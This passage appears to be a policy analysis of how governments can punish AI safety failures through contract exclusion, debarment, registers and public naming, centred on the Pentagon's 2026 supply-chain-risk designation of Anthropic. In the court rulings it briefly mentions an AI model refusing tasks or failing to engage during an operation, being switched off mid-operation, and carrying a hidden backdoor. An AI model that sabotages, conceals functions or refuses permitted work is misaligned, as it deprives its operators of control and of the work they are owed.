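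Legislators could avoid these arguments by writing exclusion into an AI law. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* distinguishes exclusions that Congress writes into statutes from those that agencies impose under the purchasing regulation. Statutory exclusions are often mandatory, punitive and fixed in length, and agencies generally cannot waive them. A law might bar a developer from new state contracts for one year after a court finds that it hid a critical safety incident. Companies would know the penalty in advance, but the state would also have to do without the supplier for that year.

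### Contract clauses and vendor certifications

A government can also write safety duties into its contracts and terminate a contract if the supplier breaches them. This is easier than debarment because the government only has to show that the supplier broke the contract. The government can demand access to records as a condition of sale, which raises the chance of detecting a breach.

The main US purchasing rules for AI come from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 covers topics including the use of government data for training, dependence on a single vendor and, as Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* notes, buying American AI. A December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, tells agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the executive order behind it, a vendor that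 breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose the contract and be charged for removing its model.

The GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have overridden sellers' licence terms. After industry objected, the agency published a narrower version on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes duties on data protection, intellectual property and ethical development that would apply only when a language model processes government data. The remedy was also in dispute. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists, among other points, a cap on what vendors pay for decommissioning, and written notice with time to fix a problem before termination for cause.

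These terms protect the government as a customer. They do not appear to require a developer to follow its published safety framework, so a company could break California's SB 53 without breaching its federal contract.

California's own purchasing measures are closer to a safety test, but they are weak so far. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (State of California, 2026), issued on 30 March, gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. Vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The list omits biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the dangers that SB 53 addresses.

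The order also calls for recommendations on suspending suppliers or making them ineligible, but only if a court has found that they unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A developer that hid a safety incident would not be covered. Another provision lets the state keep buying from a company that the federal government has improperly labelled a supply chain risk, a label the Pentagon had given Anthropic.

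Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls California's order legally modest because it only directs officials to make recommendations. Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that it does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* is more optimistic and argues that vendors cannot afford to lose access to the Californian market. That is probably true of companies that sell mainly to public bodies, but the largest developers could lose every state contract with little effect on their finances.

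Certifications are most useful when false ones have serious consequences. Bidders for larger federal contracts already certify whether they have recent convictions or judgments for fraud, but the standard form does not cover AI safety. If a contract required a developer to certify that it had run every test promised in its framework, a lie could violate the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Knowingly failing to disclose credible evidence of such a violation on a federal contract is itself a cause for debarment, so a developer that discovered the lie would risk more by staying silent.

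Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity when winning federal contracts. The claim was about what the company had told the government, so nobody had to trace a particular attack to a weakness.

### Small firms, Boeing and BP

Agencies readily exclude small suppliers. Holland & Knight's *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension And Debarment In Federal Contracting* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Small Business Administration suspended more than 1,000 firms, about a quarter of those in one of its contracting programmes, for missing a deadline to submit financial documents. The agency acted under the programme's own rules, which differ from Subpart 9.4. The failure was easy to detect and prove, and the agency did not depend on any one of the firms.

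Large suppliers fare better than smaller ones. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Valaria Vendrzyk studied American companies accused of defrauding the military in *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (1999). Companies outside the 100 largest defence contractors lost significant stock market value when news of the investigation or penalty came out, while the top 100 lost very little. Investors may have expected the Pentagon to keep buying from companies it depended on, or a single fraud may matter less to a bigger, more diverse business. The two explanations are difficult to separate.

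Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner argued in *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011) that companies treat fines for foreign bribery as a cost of doing business, and that the threat of losing government contracts would deter them more if it were credible. Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 over a worldwide bribery scheme, yet the agency overseeing its federal contracts had concluded that it was still a responsible contractor.

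The government does sometimes suspend a very large contractor. In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space units because Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while the two companies were competing for rocket launches. The Air Force also moved about seven launches, worth roughly $1 billion, to Lockheed. Officials expected the suspension to last two or three months, but it lasted about 20. During that time the Air Force granted waivers so that Boeing could still do some launch work.

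Boeing's case met nearly every condition for exclusion. The documents proved the misconduct, launches were a large part of the business of the units involved, and Lockheed could do the work. Even so, the penalty covered only a small part of the company, and its other defence contracts continued.

BP's suspension shows how long a government may wait for proof before excluding a contractor. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Everyone knew the well was BP's, but the EPA did not suspend the company from new federal contracts until November 2012, two weeks after it agreed to plead guilty to crimes including manslaughter. BP kept its existing contracts. The suspension ended in March 2014, when the company accepted five years of outside monitoring of its safety and ethics. Within a week it was bidding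 for new drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico.

The monitoring of BP may have been the most valuable result. BP had gone to court to end its suspension, with support from the British government, and the loss of new leases gave it a reason to accept an outside auditor. An AI developer in the same position might agree to let an independent expert inspect its test logs, which few other sanctions would achieve. The EPA could demand an auditor only because the harm was obvious and BP had admitted guilt.

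In *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (2017), Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide treat exclusion as the loss of future profits, so it deters only companies that value future public contracts enough. They also warn that excluding a supplier reduces competition, which can harm the buyer. If three companies can do a job and the government bars one, the other two can raise their prices and collude more easily.

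### When exclusion would deter an AI developer

The cost of exclusion depends on the company's profit from public sales, the length of the exclusion and the share of those sales that continues anyway. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue sells $200 million a year to the federal government and keeps 30% of that as profit. A three-year debarment with no exceptions would cost it $180 million. At the combined chance of 0.24, that would deter a breach worth up to about $43 million to the developer, far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million could.

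The records of Boeing and BP suggest a weaker penalty. If the same developer negotiated its return after a year and kept half of its federal business through existing contracts and waivers, it would lose $30 million. The combined chance would then have to exceed 67% to deter a breach worth $20 million, and a month's lead over rivals could be worth many times that amount.

Exclusion would do much more harm to a company that sells mainly to government. A company with $500 million in revenue, 60% of it from government, would lose $45 million on the same assumptions, and a full exclusion might bankrupt it. But few such companies train frontier models. Most are deployers, which the frontier laws do not cover.

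Exclusion could harm a supplier beyond the lost contracts. Banks, insurers and foreign governments may ask why the US government considers the supplier untrustworthy, and BP's case suggests that a company will make substantial concessions to end such questions. An AI developer that sells mainly on its reputation for safety would have more to lose from these doubts than one that sells on price.

Frontier models are easier to replace than rockets. Several American companies sell models of similar ability, and an agency that uses one for drafting documents could move to another within weeks. Moving takes longer where staff have built software around a particular model or where only one company is approved to work on a classified network. Agencies could reduce this dependence by keeping two suppliers for important tasks, which would also make a threat to exclude either of them more believable.

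If an investigation found that every frontier developer had skipped the same safeguard, an agency could not exclude them all without giving up frontier AI, and it would have trouble justifying the exclusion of just one. It could still require the safeguard in every new contract and give the work to the first company to prove that it complied.

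## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut Anthropic out of its supply chain because the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. This is the most prominent exclusion of a leading AI developer. The government did not base its case on a breach of a safety duty, such as a skipped test or a hidden incident, but the exclusion is still the best evidence of how quickly a government can exclude such a company and of the losses exclusion causes.

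### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The facts of the dispute come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

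In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. These threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

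Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority to ban that unrelated work. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the formal justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

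### What the two laws permit

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each citing a different statute. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the ordinary debarment process, and neither requires proof that anyone has been harmed.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the military's technology suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
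| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Information technology purchases more widely |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
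| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 3252 also requires him to tell Congress which ones he considered. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier advance notice and a chance to respond, but the agency can postpone both for urgent national security reasons, as Hegseth did.

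On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. The order also barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. A company that wrote weapons software with Claude would have to switch to another model, but it was less clear whether its accounts department could keep using Claude.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such questions will need to be answered case by case. It also says that contracts containing two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, may require a contractor to find and report every direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products in its government work, and to stop that use if told to. The National Law Review also expects prime contractors and agency officials to keep asking suppliers for certifications. The basis for some of this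 was uncertain, because the government had issued neither an exclusion order under the 2018 act nor government-wide instructions, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's briefing on the early litigation.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

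Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this argument. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years and had given the company a top-secret clearance in that time. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

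Lin also held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, and that a supplier who argues openly over contract terms is not an "adversary". The government had dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The department had not explained why milder measures would fail, and the wrong official had written the risk assessment. The Pentagon had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

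Her ruling struck down the punishment added to the Pentagon's choice of supplier, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one.

### The ruling in Washington

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the Section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted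 that they could second-guess Hegseth.

Those two formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which upheld the designation on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas read "manipulate" as needing no bad motive, so a supplier with "noble intentions" can still be a supply chain risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and it could train new refusals into later versions. The Pentagon could not avoid this by keeping an old model forever, because it cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's fear that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

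The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic had responded to the Pentagon's evidence afterwards and Hegseth had not changed his mind. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

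Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", means something deceptive and subversive. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

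The two courts can agree about the statutes because the definitions differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree about motive. A failed negotiation is a good explanation for why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude but a poor one for why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. That order was before Lin but not the appeals court. The majority's practical worry is also reasonable, since testing may miss a rare refusal, but the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the old one while it looked for another supplier.

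On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In a supporting brief, 17 former national security officials argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and found reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). By early December there was no news of a decision or a Supreme Court filing. The Section 4713 designation therefore stands, but it covers only the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it.

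### What the exclusion cost

The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion, so the agreement was less than 1% of its revenue.

The wider losses were probably much larger. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. By October it said the blacklisting had cost it billions in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

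These are the company's own estimates, and it had reason to make them high while it was suing. The March injunction also prevented some of the harm. PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reported that the government responded by removing its labels and allowing continued use of Claude. But even if the true loss were $1 billion, it would be five times the value of the whole agreement. Most of the loss came from other customers who feared for their own government business.

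The exclusion did not cripple Anthropic. During the dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store for the first time, according to The News International's *Anthropic seeks legal pause on Pentagon supply-chain risk decision*. On 19 November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

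OpenAI was the most visible beneficiary, announcing a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". The Pentagon had other alternatives, since Google and xAI had also won contracts of up to $200 million in 2025, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. Replacing Claude still took time. The military used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in the spring. In November Michael said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk.

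Anthropic did not change its policy. If the exclusion lost it $2 billion of revenue, 30% of which would have been profit, the exclusion cost it $600 million, as much as the largest fine that Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows against a company with $20 billion in revenue. Anthropic may have held out because giving way would also have harmed it. It said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and many of its customers and staff presumably chose it for that purpose. A developer excluded for hiding a safety failure would have no such reason to resist, so the same penalty might work better against it.

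### Using the same power against safety failures

This power would appeal to anyone who wants to punish a safety failure mainly because it is fast. Hegseth went from a social media post to a formal designation in four days, whereas the EPA took more than two and a half years to suspend BP. The evidence for the designation was a short memorandum about what Anthropic might do. An agency that suspects a developer of concealing test results, but cannot prove it, could in theory act just as fast, and the D.C. Circuit's deference on national security would make the decision hard to overturn.

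However, the law covers few safety breaches. Section 4713 concerns the risk that someone will tamper with a product to spy on the buyer, stop the product from working or cause similar harm. It would cover a developer that hid a way to disable its model, but probably not one that skipped testing its model for biological weapons risks, unless the courts stretched "manipulate" even further.

A bigger problem is that a penalty deters a breach only if complying avoids it. Anthropic was excluded for keeping a restriction, and a rival that accepted the Pentagon's terms won business. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that keeping a safeguard will lead to an exclusion costing $600 million. Keeping the safeguard then has an expected cost of $60 million. At the combined chance of 0.24 used earlier, the fine for secretly dropping it would have to rise by $250 million to offset that. California caps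 its fine at $1 million, and a developer can avoid even that by openly loosening its framework.

The former officials similarly argued in their brief that no company can keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" invites a designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer extends the concern beyond AI, asking whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk.

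Henderson's distinction between deception and open refusal would remove much of this problem. If Congress limited the power to suppliers that conceal what their products do, an agency could still act quickly against a developer with a hidden backdoor, but not against one that states its limits in the contract. The question is becoming more pressing as the government uses these powers more often. In December, *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) described new restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the latest sign of these powers' growing importance.

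## Registers, signatory lists and public naming

Most of the losses that Anthropic blamed on the Pentagon's designation came from other customers, who saw the label and worried about their own government business. A public list can hurt a company even if no court or regulator fines it. Several lists now cover AI developers, and the harm to a company left off one depends on whether it needs to be listed to trade.

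### Licences and notifications

In a licensing register, an authority checks a company before admitting it, and the company may not do business unless it is listed. A British investment firm that loses its authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority commits a crime if it keeps selling regulated services. In a notification register, a company only files its details. Failing to file breaks the law, but the authority does not vouch for the companies that file and usually cannot remove one for misconduct.

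| Register | Who must file | What happens to a company that doesn't | Can the authority remove a company for unsafe conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, every two years | $1,000 a day | No |
| Illinois disclosure statement | Large frontier developers, every year | $1,000 a day | No |
| EU database | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and of some they consider exempt | Fines; public bodies may not use an unregistered high-risk system | No, though authorities can order the system off the market |
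| China, algorithm filing | Services whose algorithms can sway public opinion | Warning, then a small fine and suspended updates | Only for false filings |
| China, generative AI filing | Generative AI services open to the public | Suspension, blocking or removal from app stores | In practice, yes |

### Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, offices and contacts. A private company must also list everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. The company must update the statement when the model changes hands or the details change, and must pay a share of the new office's costs.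 The Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same rules, with yearly renewal. Latham & Watkins note that California has no such register.

Neither statute lets the authority refuse a complete statement, or cancel one because the developer skipped a safety test, so the ban on operating without a statement does not work as a licence requirement. The listed contents of a statement do not mention safety, although New York's office may require more information and could add questions about it.

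The penalty is $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information. That comes to $365,000 a year, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for failure to file. The attorney general might also ask a court to stop the company from operating, under a general New York law against repeated illegality in business, but nobody has tested this.

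Even the small penalty is probably enough to get developers to file, because filing is cheap and both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed. Journalists will notice if a famous developer is missing. A company that has filed as a large frontier developer will also find it hard to deny later that it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But a little-known company that crosses this threshold can still stay off the list without anyone noticing.

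Legislators could turn these registers into licences by letting the authority suspend a developer's statement, for example until the developer publishes a safety framework. If a developer earned 8% of its $20 billion annual revenue in New York, a suspension would cost it about $4.4 million a day. New York's hospitals and businesses would also lose the product, so the state would probably use this power rarely.

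### The EU database after the 2026 amendments

A frontier developer appears in the EU database only if it also sells a high-risk product, such as software that ranks job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so there will be little to register until then.

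A provider can claim an exemption for a product in a high-risk category if it judges that the product poses little danger. It must still register the product, which lets outsiders see who has claimed an exemption. The Commission originally proposed dropping this duty, according to Cooley. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept it but shortened the form. A provider must still state which of the Act's exemption conditions it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the product.

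An applicant rejected by recruitment software could therefore learn which condition its maker had relied on, but not why the maker thought the product met it. National authorities can still demand the full assessment. The change does little harm once a regulator suspects a problem, but it leaves journalists and the public with less information for spotting one.

The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Removing a model from this list would reward its developer rather than punish it, because being listed brings extra duties and no benefits.

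### China's filing system

China's filing system comes closest to a licensing register for AI. Since March 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required providers of certain recommendation algorithms to file within ten working days of launch. The 2023 rules on generative AI also require a security assessment and filing for public services that can influence opinion. The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Chinese law distinguishes it from a licence.

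In practice, officials test a generative AI service before the public may use it. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. Products that use a model already on file go through a simpler registration with a provincial office. By the end of 2024 the regulator had recorded 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year, and provincial offices had registered another 105 products.

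A company that fails to file a covered algorithm and refuses to correct this faces a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. Losing access to the market matters far more. The regulator can suspend a domestic generative AI service and have a foreign one blocked. In August 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple removed a number of chatbot apps from its Chinese store. In April 2025 the regulator began a campaign against AI misuse, with unfiled services among its first targets. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, but that total includes face-swapping tools and products with other violations, so it does not show how many had failed to file.

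Unfiled services are easy to detect, because since April 2024 the regulator has told services to display their model's name and filing number, and any user can see if the number is missing. But the filing assessment deals mostly with what a service tells its users, including on political subjects. A company could skip a test for biological weapons risks, or lose control of an unreleased model, without affecting its filing.

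### The EU code's signatory list

The signatory list for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models records voluntary commitments. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Accexible, which was on an earlier version of the list, no longer appeared, without an explanation alongside it. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, were also absent.

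Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission (2025) promised in its guidelines to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. A company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain how they meet the Act, for instance through a point-by-point comparison with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which only official European standards can provide.

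Meta declined to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It called some of the code's other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

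Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Suppose a signatory has promised the AI Office a report on a new model's risks and never sends it. To fine the company, the European Commission would have to show that the company had also infringed the Act, perhaps by failing to assess those risks. The company would lose its easiest proof of compliance and probably any discount on the fine. Until August 2026 the AI Office treated signatories that were still implementing the code as acting in good faith, but the Commission has said it will enforce all the obligations with fines from that date.

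The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says that a signatory can leave at any time, but it does not mention the Commission removing one. A company that leaves has the same legal duties as before and faces the extra questions that other non-signatories get. The bad publicity from leaving might hurt it more than having to answer those questions.

The lighter scrutiny could attract companies that sign the code without intending to follow it. Suppose a developer expects a $100 million fine if the Commission proves a breach, and puts the chance of that at 0.24 if it doesn't sign. Its expected penalty is $24 million. If signing reduced the chance to 0.15 and the fine by a fifth, the expected penalty would fall to $12 million. But signatories also give the AI Office documents that could reveal breaches, so signing might instead raise the chance of detection. Occasional unannounced checks on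 signatories would make insincere signing less attractive.

Christoph argues that treating signatories and non-signatories visibly differently would give Meta and others a reason to sign. The AI Office made this difference hard to see by not naming the companies that received its first formal requests in August 2026. A separate EU code with a narrower commitment, to label AI-generated content, has attracted more signatories. Over 180 organisations have signed it, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), although it is open to a much wider range of organisations.

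### Naming by public authorities

The 2026 amendments require the AI Office to publish its enforcement decisions on the AI systems it supervises, including company names and any penalties. Article 101 has no such requirement for general-purpose models, though the Commission usually announces large fines. In both cases, the public learns a company's name only when the case is over.

Regulators could name companies earlier for breaches that are easy to check. Anyone can look on a company's website for a summary of its training data, so in August the AI Office could have named the companies without one, with little risk of error. Christoph thinks that large platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began publishing preliminary findings, well before any fine, but he does not measure the effect.

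The American states have less to publish, because they must keep incident reports confidential. But from 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish a summary of their yearly audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which must describe any material departure from the law's requirements.

Japan relies almost entirely on guidance and publicity. Its AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, tells companies to cooperate with government measures but sets no fines. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give the companies guidance, advice and information. While the bill was before parliament, officials indicated that they might publish the names of the worst offenders. In January 2026 the government asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but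 regulators in Europe and elsewhere in Asia were also pressing the company, so Japan's influence is hard to isolate.

Publicly naming a company can also draw customers to it. In April 2020 the governor of Osaka published the names of pachinko gambling halls that had ignored a request to close during the pandemic. Gamblers looking for an open hall queued outside some of them, although the halls then came under heavy pressure and most soon closed. Similarly, if an authority names an AI developer for weak restrictions, the developer might attract users who want fewer refusals.

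The best evidence for naming comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration began issuing press releases about workplaces fined more than a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below that amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. However, the agency had to inspect a workplace before naming it, so publicity increased the effect of inspections but could not replace them.

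A mistaken accusation is also hard to undo. When the Rome court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI, the company no longer owed the money, but the ruling could not undo sixteen months of headlines. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed in 2024 to name more companies while still investigating them, and dropped the main part of the plan a year later after strong industry opposition.

### Scorecards from outside government

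Non-profits and universities name developers without waiting for a legal finding. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and DeepSeek a D. The grades for OpenAI and Google DeepMind had risen slightly since July. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave none of them more than 35%.

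It is unclear whether grading developers changes their behaviour. Stanford researchers and colleagues publish the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much developers disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because companies gave the researchers previously unpublished information. In the 2025 edition it fell to about 40. Changes to the criteria explain some of the fall, but Meta's drop from 60 to 31 suggests that companies also became less open. The small gains in the *AI Safety Index* came as developers were preparing for the EU code and California's SB 53, so the grades may have played no part in them.

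Specific complaints seem to work better than grades. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation and published a model card about three weeks later, after public criticism. xAI did much the same with Grok 4 that summer. In both cases the omission was visible and easy to fix. A scorecard depends mainly on what companies publish or tell the graders, so it cannot reveal a test that a company skipped in private.

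### What bad publicity costs

Economists usually estimate reputational damage from share prices. They measure how far a company's value falls when news of misconduct breaks, after allowing for market-wide movements. They then subtract the fines, damages and legal costs that investors could expect, and attribute the rest to lost reputation. The remainder can include other losses, such as profits that depended on the misconduct.

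For fraud, the reputational damage is large. *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, 1993) studied companies accused of fraud against private parties and government agencies. These companies lost an average of 1.34% of their value, about $61 million, when the press first reported the allegations. Expected penalties and legal costs accounted for only about 6.5% of that loss. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misleading accounts, and estimated the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined.

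Studies have found little or no reputational loss when companies harm third parties rather than customers or investors. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly studied 478 cases and found that companies' value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, which left almost no loss to attribute to reputation. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo compared both kinds of victim in British financial cases. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but they occurred only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt third parties, share prices did not fall and may have risen slightly.

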